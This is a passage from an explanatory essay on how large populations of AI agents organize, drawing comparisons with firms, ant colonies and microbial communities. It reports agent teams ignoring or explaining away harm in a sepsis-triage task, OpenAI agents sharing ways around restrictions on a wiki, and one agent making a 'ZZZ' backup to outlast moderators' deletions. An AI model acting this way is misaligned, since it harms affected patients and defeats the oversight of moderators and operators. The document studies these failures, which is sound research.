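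|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 37% |
| 0.78 | about 7 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 99% |

Imas and colleagues set the coordination of their human coders and writers at 0.75. The average for all the humans in the example is about 0.78, so an AI that matches the average human has a best group size of about seven.

When *y* is greater than 1, there is no best group size. 1 − *y* is then negative, so the two sides of the equation can never be equal, and output per member keeps rising as the group grows. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative". When *y* is exactly 1, output per member keeps rising toward a ceiling.

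Just below the threshold, the formula forecasts actual size poorly. A small error in measuring *y* changes the result a lot, since the best size is 34 when *y* is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Output per member also varies little around the best size. At 0.99, it is within 3 percent of its maximum for any group from 50 to 5,000 members, so deadlines, hardware and demand would determine how many agents an operator runs.

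The example also shows how a firm benefits from members with different skills. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The model measures a firm's competence as the harmonic mean of its average skills, which penalizes weakness in either one, so a lone coder has a competence of 1.8 and a balanced team has 5. Six such specialists together produce about 83 units. Adding a coordinator, who has the economy's lowest score, 1, at both tasks but scores 0.97 at coordination, raises the team's output by about 10 percent, to 91 units.

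Copies of one model have identical skills, so mixing them doesn't change their average skill, and none is naturally better at coordinating than the others. If a lead agent helps a group of copies, the benefit must come from the role itself. For instance, an agent that only coordinates can keep its limited working memory free for the overall plan.

In the model, better AI leads to very different economies depending on which ability improves. If AI becomes better than every human at the tasks but no better at coordinating, its firms stay at about seven copies. If coordination rises above 1 and demand is very large, a single giant firm takes over the market. When demand is limited, further gains in competence can shrink that firm because it needs fewer agents to serve everyone.

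Imas and colleagues say these outcomes are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not empirical forecasts. They also call the formula a little "ad hoc". The value 7/4 is illustrative and isn't based on measurement. Doubling φ would raise the best size at a coordination of 0.75 from 6 to 13. The model's firm is also a single block without teams, whereas a real company with a million agents could run them in groups of seven. The model's separation of the two abilities is useful to forecasters because most tests of AI models measure competence and provide very little information about how large a group of them can usefully grow.

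### What additional agents have achieved

The closest thing to a measurement of coordination comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's September post *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 475*. The post treats a swarm as another way of applying more computing power to a problem. According to Ord, using ten times as many agents achieves as much as letting a single agent use three to five times as many tokens.

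Ord writes the return to multiplying the agents by ten as 10^λ. Economists who study research call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it falls when researchers get in one another's way. A return of 3 gives λ = log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, and a return of 5 gives about 0.70. Going from one agent to 1,000 takes three tenfold steps, so if λ stays constant over that range, 1,000 agents do as much as one agent using 27 to 125 times as many tokens (3³ to 5³).

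The same numbers imply that for the group to match one agent's result, each of its 1,000 agents needs only 1/27 to 1/125 as many tokens as that agent. The group could therefore finish 27 to 125 times sooner, but it would use 8 to 37 times as many tokens in total. Similarly, the four agents in Ord's own example needed about twice as many tokens as one agent and could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

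In the formula of Imas and colleagues, the total output of a very large group grows roughly as *m* to the power *y*. Using Ord's exponent, λ, for *y* gives a best size of between two and five agents. The comparison is rough, because Ord measures performance in equivalent tokens while Imas and colleagues measure goods for sale. Even so, the result is so far below 10,000 that the size of the Navier–Stokes group needs another explanation. The obvious one is haste, since OpenAI was acting on a rumor of a rival's success, and a company in that position may be willing to pay many times more for an answer this week. A human firm can seldom buy speed this way because it can't recruit and train thousands of people for a few days' work.

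Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents save time but doubts that they do much else. He argues that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether, so even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. His evidence includes figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Experiments also need chips and time to run, so these figures can't show how much of the gap came from poor coordination.

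Naam's argument and Ord's estimate are compatible. Ord converts agents into equivalent tokens, and Naam observes that extra thinking time has steeply diminishing returns. A group equivalent to 100 times the tokens may therefore be only slightly better at a very hard problem. Naam also says that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of splitting up problems would change his conclusion.

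Some of the shortfall arises because some work must wait for other work, however well agents cooperate. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks made of steps, where agents can start a step only after finishing the steps it builds on. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, with proportions taken partly from two real searches for better ways to train AI models. Each step below the first layer depends on at least one step in the layer above, so the deepest steps come at the end of a chain of 17. If all steps took equally long, any number of perfectly coordinated agents could work at most about 43 times as fast as one agent (723/17). Chai makes deeper steps slower, which changes the exact figure. Imas and colleagues' formula has no such limit because it assumes that there is always more work ready to divide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a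 technological singularity* treats the limit as one that can rise as technology advances.

### Older tests of agent teams

Many claims about how badly AI agents coordinate go back to two studies from 2025. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

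The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step constrains the next. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task set. Teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first.

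Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than the lone agent. Their results therefore show what happens when an operator splits a budget, but not what happens when an operator adds agents and pays for them, as the companies did in 2026. The 45 percent threshold fits the later projects reasonably well, since no single agent was known to be able to do those jobs. Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing, but accounted for only 37 percent of the variation in performance.

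The other study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Mert Cemri and colleagues. They annotated 1,642 records of agent teams built with seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. According to *ToMAS* (2026), poor specifications and coordination caused most of the failures, and weak models were a lesser cause. Imas and colleagues cite the study for failure rates of 41 to 87 percent. These rates don't isolate coordination failures, because a single agent would have failed at some of the same tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because even organizations of sophisticated individuals fail when their structure is flawed.

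Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and most teams of that period relied on instructions alone to make agents cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would not last. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports some of the older findings. It compared a single agent with teams of up to seven and found that adding agents improved accuracy at a roughly proportional cost, but only when the underlying model was good enough. Performance peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. Of the tasks that agents solved in each arrangement, they solved fewer than half consistently across runs.

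Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, goes further in the other direction in *The Dot and the Swarm*. Mollick had expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful design, much like building a company, but withdrew that view in October 2026 and concluded that organizing work is one more thing AI can learn. The two Fermat projects give some support to each side. The first succeeded only after people supplied a better structure, as Cemri and colleagues would have predicted. The second, which came later and used a newer model, succeeded with a lead agent and a plain database. Mollick's change of mind also concerns who designs the organization, and agents that organize themselves may still end up with managers and departments.

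### When responsibility falls between members

Companies can also fail when many people could have noticed a problem and each left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it among AI agents by comparing one agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the basic team, a manager split a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another.

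One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between treating enough patients with sepsis and staying within the cost limit.

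Teams tended to favor money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the other two. The second task, a news recommender, involved a tradeoff between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A forecaster therefore can't assume that better models will close the gap, or that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another.

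To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than a single agent, and some agents that noticed harm passed on the responsibility, explained the harm away or ignored it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage on sepsis was 24 points. After accounting for testing, noticing and fixing, the advantage fell to 4 points, so the three behaviors were associated with 84 percent of the gap. For the recommender, they were associated with only 16 percent, which could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that the 84 percent is not a causal estimate, because they randomly assigned the team structures but not the three behaviors.

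Many obvious remedies did not consistently close the gap on the sepsis task, including a group chat, various forms of review, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the best remedy, before dividing the work, the manager wrote down what the system had to do to be safe, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to test the whole program and change any file. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the basic team, averaged across models.

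| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 12 |
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Safety document alone | 15 | 5 |
| Safety lead alone | 26 | 2 |
| Document and lead together | 32 | 9 |

The document and the lead seem to work differently. The lead made agents more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found, while the document did not change how often they tested. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder's decisions more cautious. They found a similar pattern in a third setting, where larger teams running on the older model Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent.

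These experiments are good evidence that the problem occurs, but weaker evidence of how large it would be elsewhere. All the models came from Anthropic, the tasks forced a conflict between two goals, and each coder in the basic team had a narrow assignment. Users often want agents to stay within such assignments, since agents that rewrite one another's work without permission can also cause harm.

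### How far the comparison with firms holds

Human firms are most comparable to a population of agents with one principal. Employees of a firm work for one owner on jobs that somebody has divided up, and so did the agents in the two mathematics projects. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures Cemri and colleagues found in teams that share a workspace to those of agents with separate principals and private information. Some failures arise only when principals differ, while others, such as repeating steps or losing the conversation history, are failures of a shared process. A forecaster who expects agents from several companies to deal with one another should therefore expect different failures from those that a comparison with firms would suggest.

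Attention is limited in groups of AI agents, as it is in firms. An agent can read faster than any human manager, but it can use only a limited amount of text at once, and Kim and colleagues note that a team has to compress what its members know into messages. Agent groups therefore have some of the same reasons as firms to delegate, summarize and put one member in charge of the whole. That member doesn't have to be permanent. In OpenAI's unplanned group, other agents took the lead when the work changed.

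AI agents, however, lack much of what shapes a human firm. Imas and colleagues list three causes of decreasing returns in human organizations: limited attention and memory, knowledge that people can't easily put into words, and careers that give each person goals of their own. Copies of a model have no careers or wages to protect, so they lack an employee's usual reasons to hide bad news or defend a department. Training that scores each agent separately could give them similar motives. Copies also share all their trained knowledge and can hand over entire files and working notes, though the recipient still has to use tokens to read them.

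Firms keep departments and job titles partly because finding and training a replacement takes months. An operator of AI agents can start a thousand of them for an afternoon, stop them, and start a different thousand. Agent groups should therefore change size and reassign roles mid-job far more often than firms do, so the typical headcount of human teams or companies is a poor starting estimate for the size of an agent group.

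Copies may fall well short of perfect coordination even without careers, wages and private knowledge, so Imas and colleagues' threshold may not be close. Ord's exponent is evidence for this, at least for the agents Ord examined, and so is the tendency of agents to stop cooperating when developers train them in groups. The sepsis teams are perhaps the clearest case. Their members were copies of one model with the same stated goals and access to the same files, yet none of them took responsibility for the whole task. Because this kind of failure does not require selfish members, removing human motives from an organization will not prevent it, and someone must still be responsible for the whole, as in a firm.

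## Insect colonies

No ant is in charge of its colony. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and no worker knows how much food the colony has or how many others are out looking for more. *Swarm Smarts* (Bonabeau and Théraulaz, 2000) quotes the poet Maurice Maeterlinck, who asked of such colonies, "What is it that governs here?" Biologists can now answer much of that question. If the mechanisms that organize ant colonies also operate among AI agents, thousands of agents could organize themselves without managers.

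### How ants settle on the shorter path

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea of stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites build. As Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, it explained how the insects' work could look coordinated when each one seemed to work alone. Termites respond to what has already been built. A termite that comes across a pellet of soil tends to drop its own pellet there, and the growing pile attracts more pellets until it becomes a pillar.

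Ants do something similar with pheromone, a scent they lay down as they walk. Suppose two branches lead from a nest to some food, and an ant takes one minute to cross the short branch and two minutes to cross the long one.

1. A hundred ants set out. Neither branch smells of anything yet, so about 50 take each.
2. The ants go back and forth, laying pheromone in both directions. In four minutes, each ant on the short branch crosses it four times and each ant on the long branch crosses twice. The short branch now has 200 layers of scent and the long one 100.
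3. Ants prefer the stronger scent. If the chance of taking a branch is proportional to the square of its scent, a common modeling assumption, it is 200²/(200² + 100²), or 80 percent, for the short branch.
4. Over the next four minutes, 80 ants use the short branch and 20 the long one. The totals rise to 520 and 140, and the chance of taking the short branch rises to 93 percent.
5. Pheromone evaporates. The long branch gets too little traffic to replace what it loses, and its trail fades.

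*An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes this process in Argentine ants, which link their nests with a tangle of trails. Evaporation then prunes the trails to the more direct routes. No ant has to measure or compare anything. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* reports that robots that could not detect forks, and were programmed only to wander and avoid obstacles, behaved at forks much as Argentine ants do. The exact response of a single ant is less certain. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* points out that models of trails had largely assumed this response, so the square in step 3 is a convenient assumption.

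AI agents can coordinate through traces too, and some developers rely on this. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), a single prompt sets up a group of agents that run on a schedule and share a list of issues. Some agents test the software and file the problems they find, others pick up those problems and propose fixes, and a third group reviews the fixes before merging them.

Stigmergy is better at collecting contributions than at fitting them together. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues (2026) had about 40 anonymous people write a story and a discussion paper by building on one another's text. The results were creative and varied but not very coherent. The first Fermat team had a similar problem. Every piece of its proof was correct, but the proof contained hundreds of copies of the same lemma.

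### How workers divide the jobs

Trails lead ants to food, but something else has to determine how many ants forage and how many feed the larvae. The usual explanation is the response-threshold model. Every job gives off a stimulus *s*, such as the hunger signals of larvae, and every worker has a threshold *θ* for that job. In the version given by *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, with its exponent set to 2, a worker takes up the job with probability

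*s*²/(*s*² + *θ*²)

The probability is one half when the stimulus equals the threshold. Take two workers, A with a threshold of 2 and B with a threshold of 8:

| Stimulus *s* | Chance that A works | Chance that B works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

The stimulus grows while a job goes undone and shrinks when an ant does it. Suppose it rises by 1 each hour, and an hour's work by either ant lowers it by 2. The two ants together must then work 30 minutes an hour to keep it steady. On average the stimulus settles near 1.8, where A works about 27 minutes an hour and B about 3. A looks like a specialist, though it was never assigned the job. If A dies, the stimulus climbs to 8 and B works 30 minutes an hour in response to it, without detecting that A is gone.

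The ants divide the job unevenly mainly because their thresholds differ. If both thresholds were 2, the ants would share the job equally. In a colony of a thousand ants with the same threshold, a rising stimulus would bring almost all of them to the same job at about the same time. The model therefore predicts that identical AI agents looking at the same list of tasks will duplicate one another's work unless something leads them to different tasks. This fits the record from 2026, when the unplanned group and the early Fermat attempts both had trouble with duplication. A simple fix is to let agents claim tasks, as the second Fermat team did.

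*Ants in a Labyrinth* cites good evidence for response thresholds in ants, bees, wasps and termites, but thresholds only partly explain division of labor. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* tested the threshold model on small colonies that mixed ants of different genotypes, ages or body types. Thresholds reproduced only some of the patterns, and the model also had to include differences in how efficiently the ants worked. *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization* describes another way specialization can arise, in which members influence one another's preferences and mix mostly with those who behave alike. Copies of an AI model can specialize this way too. Two agents that start out identical will have read different files after an hour, and each will be better prepared to continue its own work than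 the other's.

### Why workers serve the colony

Most workers in an ant or bee colony never reproduce. *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* describes this division between reproducing and working as the most fundamental one in the evolution of such societies. The division was a puzzle for Darwin's theory because a worker without offspring can't pass on the traits that make it helpful.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. Natural selection can favor a gene for helping when

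*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier they are than two random members of the population to share a gene. Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual genetic system in which males hatch from unfertilized eggs and carry one set of chromosomes. Sisters with the same father all receive his entire set, so their relatedness is 3/4, compared with 1/2 in humans. If a worker gives up two offspring and a full sister gains three, then *rb* is 2.25, which is more than 2, and the gene for helping spreads. For half-sisters, with an *r* of 1/4, it doesn't.

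High relatedness explains less than it first seemed to. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, and termites have sterile workers without the unusual genetics. Many workers can also lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own son (1/2) than to the queen's (1/4). Honeybee workers seldom raise sons of their own because other workers eat the eggs. Biologists call this worker policing, and Hamilton's rule explains it too. When a queen has mated with ten males equally, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is about 0.15, so she does better by removing their eggs and raising the queen's sons. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, so much of the workers' apparent selflessness is enforced.

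### Copies are not sisters

This reasoning may not extend to AI agents. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If that counted as a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule would become *b* > *c*, and an agent should accept any loss that brings another copy a larger gain. A thousand copies would then cooperate better than any ant colony.

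The inference fails because relatedness matters in insects only through inheritance. A worker's help spreads the genes for helping, since her relatives carry them into the next generation. An AI agent that helps another copy doesn't cause more copies to exist. Developers copy the model whether or not it helps, and training changes its weights, so what matters is which acts training rewards. A rough counterpart of Hamilton's rule would be *wb* > *c*, where *b* is the gain in other agents' scores, *c* is the loss in the helper's own score, and *w* is the weight the helper's reward puts on the others' scores.

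Suppose an agent can spend effort that loses it 1 point and gains another agent 3. If training scores each agent alone, *w* is 0 and the act counts as a loss of 1, even though the two agents are identical. If training rewards the group's total, *w* is 1 and the act counts as a gain of 2. Ranking the agents against one another would make *w* negative, and training would then discourage even help that takes no points from the helper. The formula leaves out factors such as favors returned later and habits of helpfulness that agents learn from working with people.

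After training, an agent's goals come mostly from its instructions. One copy of a model can negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, and neither has a reason to concede just because they share weights. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expect agents to meet both clones of themselves and agents built by other companies. They warn that agents that each behave well may not behave well as a group.

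The agents in OpenAI's July incident are evidence against all this, because they risked their own tasks to help others. NextDraft's *The Writing is Through the Wall* quotes an essay in which Nate Soares describes one agent that conceded "our task doesn't benefit" and joined in anyway. With individual scoring, *w* should have been close to 0. But many of these agents had little left to lose, so *c* was also close to 0, and a slight inclination to help would have been enough to make them join in. Similarly, older workers in insect colonies, which have the least life left to lose, tend to take on the most dangerous jobs.

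Commentators disagree about how much the agents' own words reveal. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes one camp that sees agents sacrificing themselves for a collective and another that sees an ordinary security failure. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* objects that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what produced its behavior. This objection weakens claims about the agents' motives more than claims about their conduct, since they did run the experiments. The agents also called their group a "swarm", and *When models identify as a swarm* asks whether that label affected how they behaved. Models learn from human writing, which often describes insects dying for the hive, so some of the agents' resemblance to insect colonies may come from what they read in training.

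Clonal raider ants have no queen, and their workers lay eggs without mating, so nestmates can be almost genetically identical. In 2013, Serafino Teseo and colleagues reported that these ants attack and kill nestmates whose ovaries are active while the colony is raising larvae. If ants this closely related still police each other in this way, a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI agents with identical weights will have no need for policing.

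### SwarmWorld

Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler published a more direct test of the insect comparison in August 2026. Their experiment, SwarmWorld, put hundreds of initially identical language-model agents into a simulated space with materials and a fixed set of actions. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents designed devices and wrote the programs that control them. Each agent saw only what was near it and the traces others had left. At the end, the researchers removed the agents and exposed the devices to disturbances the agents had never seen. The simulator determined whether each device still worked, so the agents couldn't succeed by persuading one another that it did.

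As a strict control, the researchers also ran agents in isolation and kept the best of their results, a method known as best-of-N. A large group will find more than a single agent does just by making more attempts, and comparing the two would make that gain look like an effect of communication.

Agents that shared a world built a wider and more resilient collection of technologies than isolated agents did, but isolated search remained competitive for finding the single strongest device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the advantage of sharing a world is "bounded" and that interaction helps most when performance depends on building and maintaining a whole technological ecology.

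Copying can reduce the chance that a population finds an exceptional design. Suppose each independent search has a 1 percent chance of finding one. If 200 agents work alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If they copy one another so much that they make only 20 independent searches, the chance drops to 18 percent. Copying does much less harm in maintenance, where an agent needs to know what exists and how to repair it, and a second brilliant design is worth little if the first has broken down.

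In one Anthropic experiment, a swarm of agents hunted for software bugs, and an agent that missed a bug did not undermine the other agents' work. Anthropic found coordination much harder on larger software projects, where agents depend on one another. Interaction therefore seems most useful for the kind of work where it is hardest to get right.

The SwarmWorld agents also specialized without anyone assigning roles. Envisioning lists explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, while the passage in Downes has maintainers and cultural brokers in place of the last two. Agents changed roles as the collection of technologies matured, much as ants change jobs when the colony's needs change. Most reuse of a technology began when an agent observed an existing device, not when another agent described one. This is stigmergy in Grassé's sense, and it appeared even though the agents could communicate.

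The network was less like an ant trail, because the agents formed lasting clusters around particular technologies, with a few local hubs and some agents that linked clusters. This shows that identical agents can develop different roles, but it is less clear whether they would do so outside a simulation whose rules reward a varied collection of devices.

### What ants don't do

*AI Colonies Are Coming*, an opinion article in TIME (Giansiracusa, 2026), makes a larger claim for the comparison, arguing that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together rather than what each can do alone. Even if that is true, we can't infer from it how the colony will be organized, since a large company also accomplishes what no employee could alone.

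In *Ant Colonies in the Machine*, Houston (2026) expects groups of small, persistent models to work like ant colonies on whatever devices they can reach, and to become as hard to get rid of as ants. An ant colony sends out many limited workers. Most find nothing, but the colony still makes progress because successful paths attract more workers. Houston's argument is plausible for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and success is easy to recognize, such as trying many passwords. It is weaker for a long proof, where one wrong step can invalidate everything built on it.

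Houston started with a group of agents that had used an old German wiki as a message board during a test of retrieving information from the web. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found about 18,000 posts whose writers identified themselves as OpenAI's agents. The posts included shared answers and ways around restrictions, and later agents could follow them as ants follow a trail. Unlike ants, though, one agent planned for the trail's removal. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that the backup would be deleted last.

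This foresight is the main objection to the insect comparison. Capable agents plan, argue and appoint coordinators, as the unplanned group at OpenAI did within a day. In *TerraLingua*, a simulation in which agents have limited resources and lifespans but leave lasting artifacts, the agents divided labor and tried to set up forms of government. Ants do nothing like this because no ant could use an overview of the colony. An agent can read a summary of what a thousand others are doing and act on it, so once such a summary is easy to produce, the group does better if some members read it and direct the rest.

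Agents can follow a coordinator's orders and also be guided by traces that other agents leave. OpenAI's coordinator posted its orders on a message board that any later arrival could read, so the same posts served as instructions and as traces. The insect comparison therefore predicts where agents will keep their shared knowledge better than it predicts whether some of them will take charge. Its predictions about authority should be most accurate for groups of weak models, or for agents that can read only a small part of the record.

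### Circling on their own trail

Army ants are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead. If a group loses contact with the rest of the column, the ants at its front can run into the group's own trail and start to follow it. Every lap strengthens the scent, so the ants keep walking in a circle, sometimes until they die. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a ring in British Guiana that was about 1,200 feet around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete.

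A milder form of the same fault is much more common. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* reports that many species can't switch to a better source of food once most foragers are using a poorer one. They fail to switch for the same reason that almost no ant will try the short branch if it opens only after the long one has 1,000 layers of scent. Species whose pheromone evaporates quickly can switch more easily, but they are worse at continuing to use a source that lasts.

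Populations of AI agents have reinforced their own errors, though nobody seems to have documented one going around in a closed loop like Beebe's ants. In the unplanned group at OpenAI, every post about the apparently nonexistent grading check gave later readers another reason to believe in it.

Laboratory experiments show how little it takes to start such a process. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes groups of up to 1,000 agents that converged on a meaningless option by following the majority. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues (2026) paired agents at random, had each pick a word, and rewarded them when their choices matched. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, some populations settled on the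 opposite of what each agent would have chosen alone, and two populations built from the same model could reach opposite outcomes just because one was larger.

These agents made simple choices with no right answer, so they had nothing to check the majority against. The Fermat agents, by contrast, could check their proofs in Lean. Reinforced errors should be most common where agents' only evidence is what other agents have written, and where old posts stay as prominent as new ones. Developers can change both conditions by testing claims outside the group and letting unconfirmed notes expire, as pheromones evaporate.

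## Microbial communities

A pinch of soil can hold hundreds of kinds of bacteria. Unlike the ants in a colony, they are barely related and compete for the same food, but they still form communities that carry out the same chemical processes even as some species disappear and others replace them. Biologists can explain much of this without assuming any plan, leader or loyalty, so microbes are an obvious comparison for AI agents that have no common owner.

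The comparison to microbial communities fits agents that work for many principals and meet in an open environment, such as a public website. These agents copy useful instructions or tools from one another, and people keep running the useful agents and drop the rest. The three populations documented in 2026 differed because each belonged to a single company.

### Living on leftovers

In cross-feeding, bacteria consume chemicals that other bacteria make and release. According to *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions*, most microbes depend on others for some chemicals and release some themselves.

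In 2018, Goldford, Lu and colleagues showed how much order this can produce in *Emergent simplicity in microbial community assembly*. They grew microbes from 12 soil and leaf samples, each with between 110 and 1,290 genetic variants, in a liquid with glucose as the only carbon source. Every 48 hours they diluted each culture 125-fold into fresh liquid. A population has to double about seven times to recover from that (2⁷ = 128), so the 12 transfers amounted to about 84 generations.

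Between 4 and 17 variants survived in each culture, although classic ecological models predict that only one species will survive when all of them compete for a single food. The surviving species differed widely from sample to sample, but all 12 cultures ended with similar proportions of the same bacterial families. Goldford and colleagues then started eight cultures from each sample. For 9 of the 12 samples, the eight cultures ended with different species but the same mix of families.

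The mix of bacterial families in a culture depended on its food. Citrate and leucine each produced a distinct mix, and a program trained on the results could identify the food from the families present with 97.3 percent accuracy. Two cultures with the same food were more alike than two cultures from the same sample.

Cross-feeding explains why the weaker competitors survived. The researchers grew four common bacteria from one community separately until the glucose was gone, filtered out the cells, and gave each bacterium the liquid left by each of the others. All four grew on every other's leftovers about as well as on glucose. In a simulation of competing species, one species took over when none released by-products, and many coexisted when they released by-products at random.

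Bacteria in the same family tend to have similar metabolisms. The food supply therefore seems to determine which jobs exist, while chance and history determine which species do them. The corresponding forecast for agents is that the tasks people pay for will determine the mix of roles, such as how many agents search, write or check, but whose agents fill those roles will be much harder to predict. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment, which would give the same tasks to several open populations that started with different agents.

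Even among microbes, the result may not extend far beyond simple diets. *Community state shifts driven by total carbon availability over resource complexity* describes 16 species grown together in 96 food environments. The amount of food changed the communities much more than its variety did, and at some levels their composition shifted abruptly. Similarly, the mix of roles on a small platform may not predict the mix after demand grows tenfold.

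### Public goods and cheats

Some microbial activities benefit cells only when many cells do them at once. A single cell that secretes a digestive enzyme loses most of it to the surrounding water. *More than Simple Parasites* explains how many bacteria solve this through quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signal molecule, the signal builds up as the population becomes denser, and at a certain concentration it switches on the same genes in all the cells. Biologists first described this in *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that glows when enough of them are present.

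The enzyme is a public good, since any cell nearby can use the food it releases. Cells that use the food without making the enzyme are called cheats. Suppose a cell leaves one offspring when there is no enzyme, and five more when every cell makes it, with the gain proportional to the share of cells that make it. Making the enzyme reduces a producer's offspring by one.

In a well-mixed flask where half the cells are producers, every cell gains 2.5 offspring. Cheats leave 3.5 offspring each and producers leave 2.5, so producers make up only 42 percent of the next generation (2.5/6). If each cell instead starts its own droplet, its descendants live only with one another. Producers then leave five offspring each (1 + 5 − 1) and cheats leave one, so producers rise to 83 percent (5/6). The table shows both cases over successive generations, with single cells starting new droplets in every generation.

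| Generation | Producers, well mixed | Average offspring, well mixed | Producers, in droplets | Average offspring, in droplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 3.0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 42% | 2.7 | 83% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.3 | 96% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.9 | 99% | 5.0 |

Most real groups lie between these extremes. Let *r* be the share of producers around a typical producer minus the share around a typical cheat. Producers gain 5*r* more than cheats from their surroundings and lose 1 by making the enzyme, so they spread when 5*r* > 1, or *r* > 0.2. This is Hamilton's rule, with clustering in place of the family ties in an ant nest.

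The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes molecules that collect scarce iron, but some cells, called cheats, use these molecules without making them. *War and peace* reports that producers beat cheats when a single clone founded each group, and that cheats won when several clones did.

Cheats can also arise by mutation. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers grew *P. aeruginosa* with casein, a milk protein, as its only food and repeatedly moved the culture to fresh broth. The bacterium digests casein with a secreted enzyme, which it makes in response to quorum sensing. Within 100 generations, mutants appeared whose receptor for the signal worked barely or not at all, usually because of a change in a single letter of DNA. These mutants can't grow alone on protein, but they outgrow the producers in a mixture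 because, as *Putting theory to the test* explains, they save the resources needed to make the enzyme and still eat the food it releases.

The mutants quickly rose to between 25 and 50 percent of the population, then stopped spreading. According to the arithmetic above, they should have taken over, so the arithmetic leaves out whatever held them back. Biologists think this was a form of policing. Private benefits can also discourage cheating. Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, point out that the same signal controls an enzyme that stays inside the cell and helps it break down a nutrient called adenosine. A cell that stops responding to the signal should therefore harm itself where adenosine is an important food.

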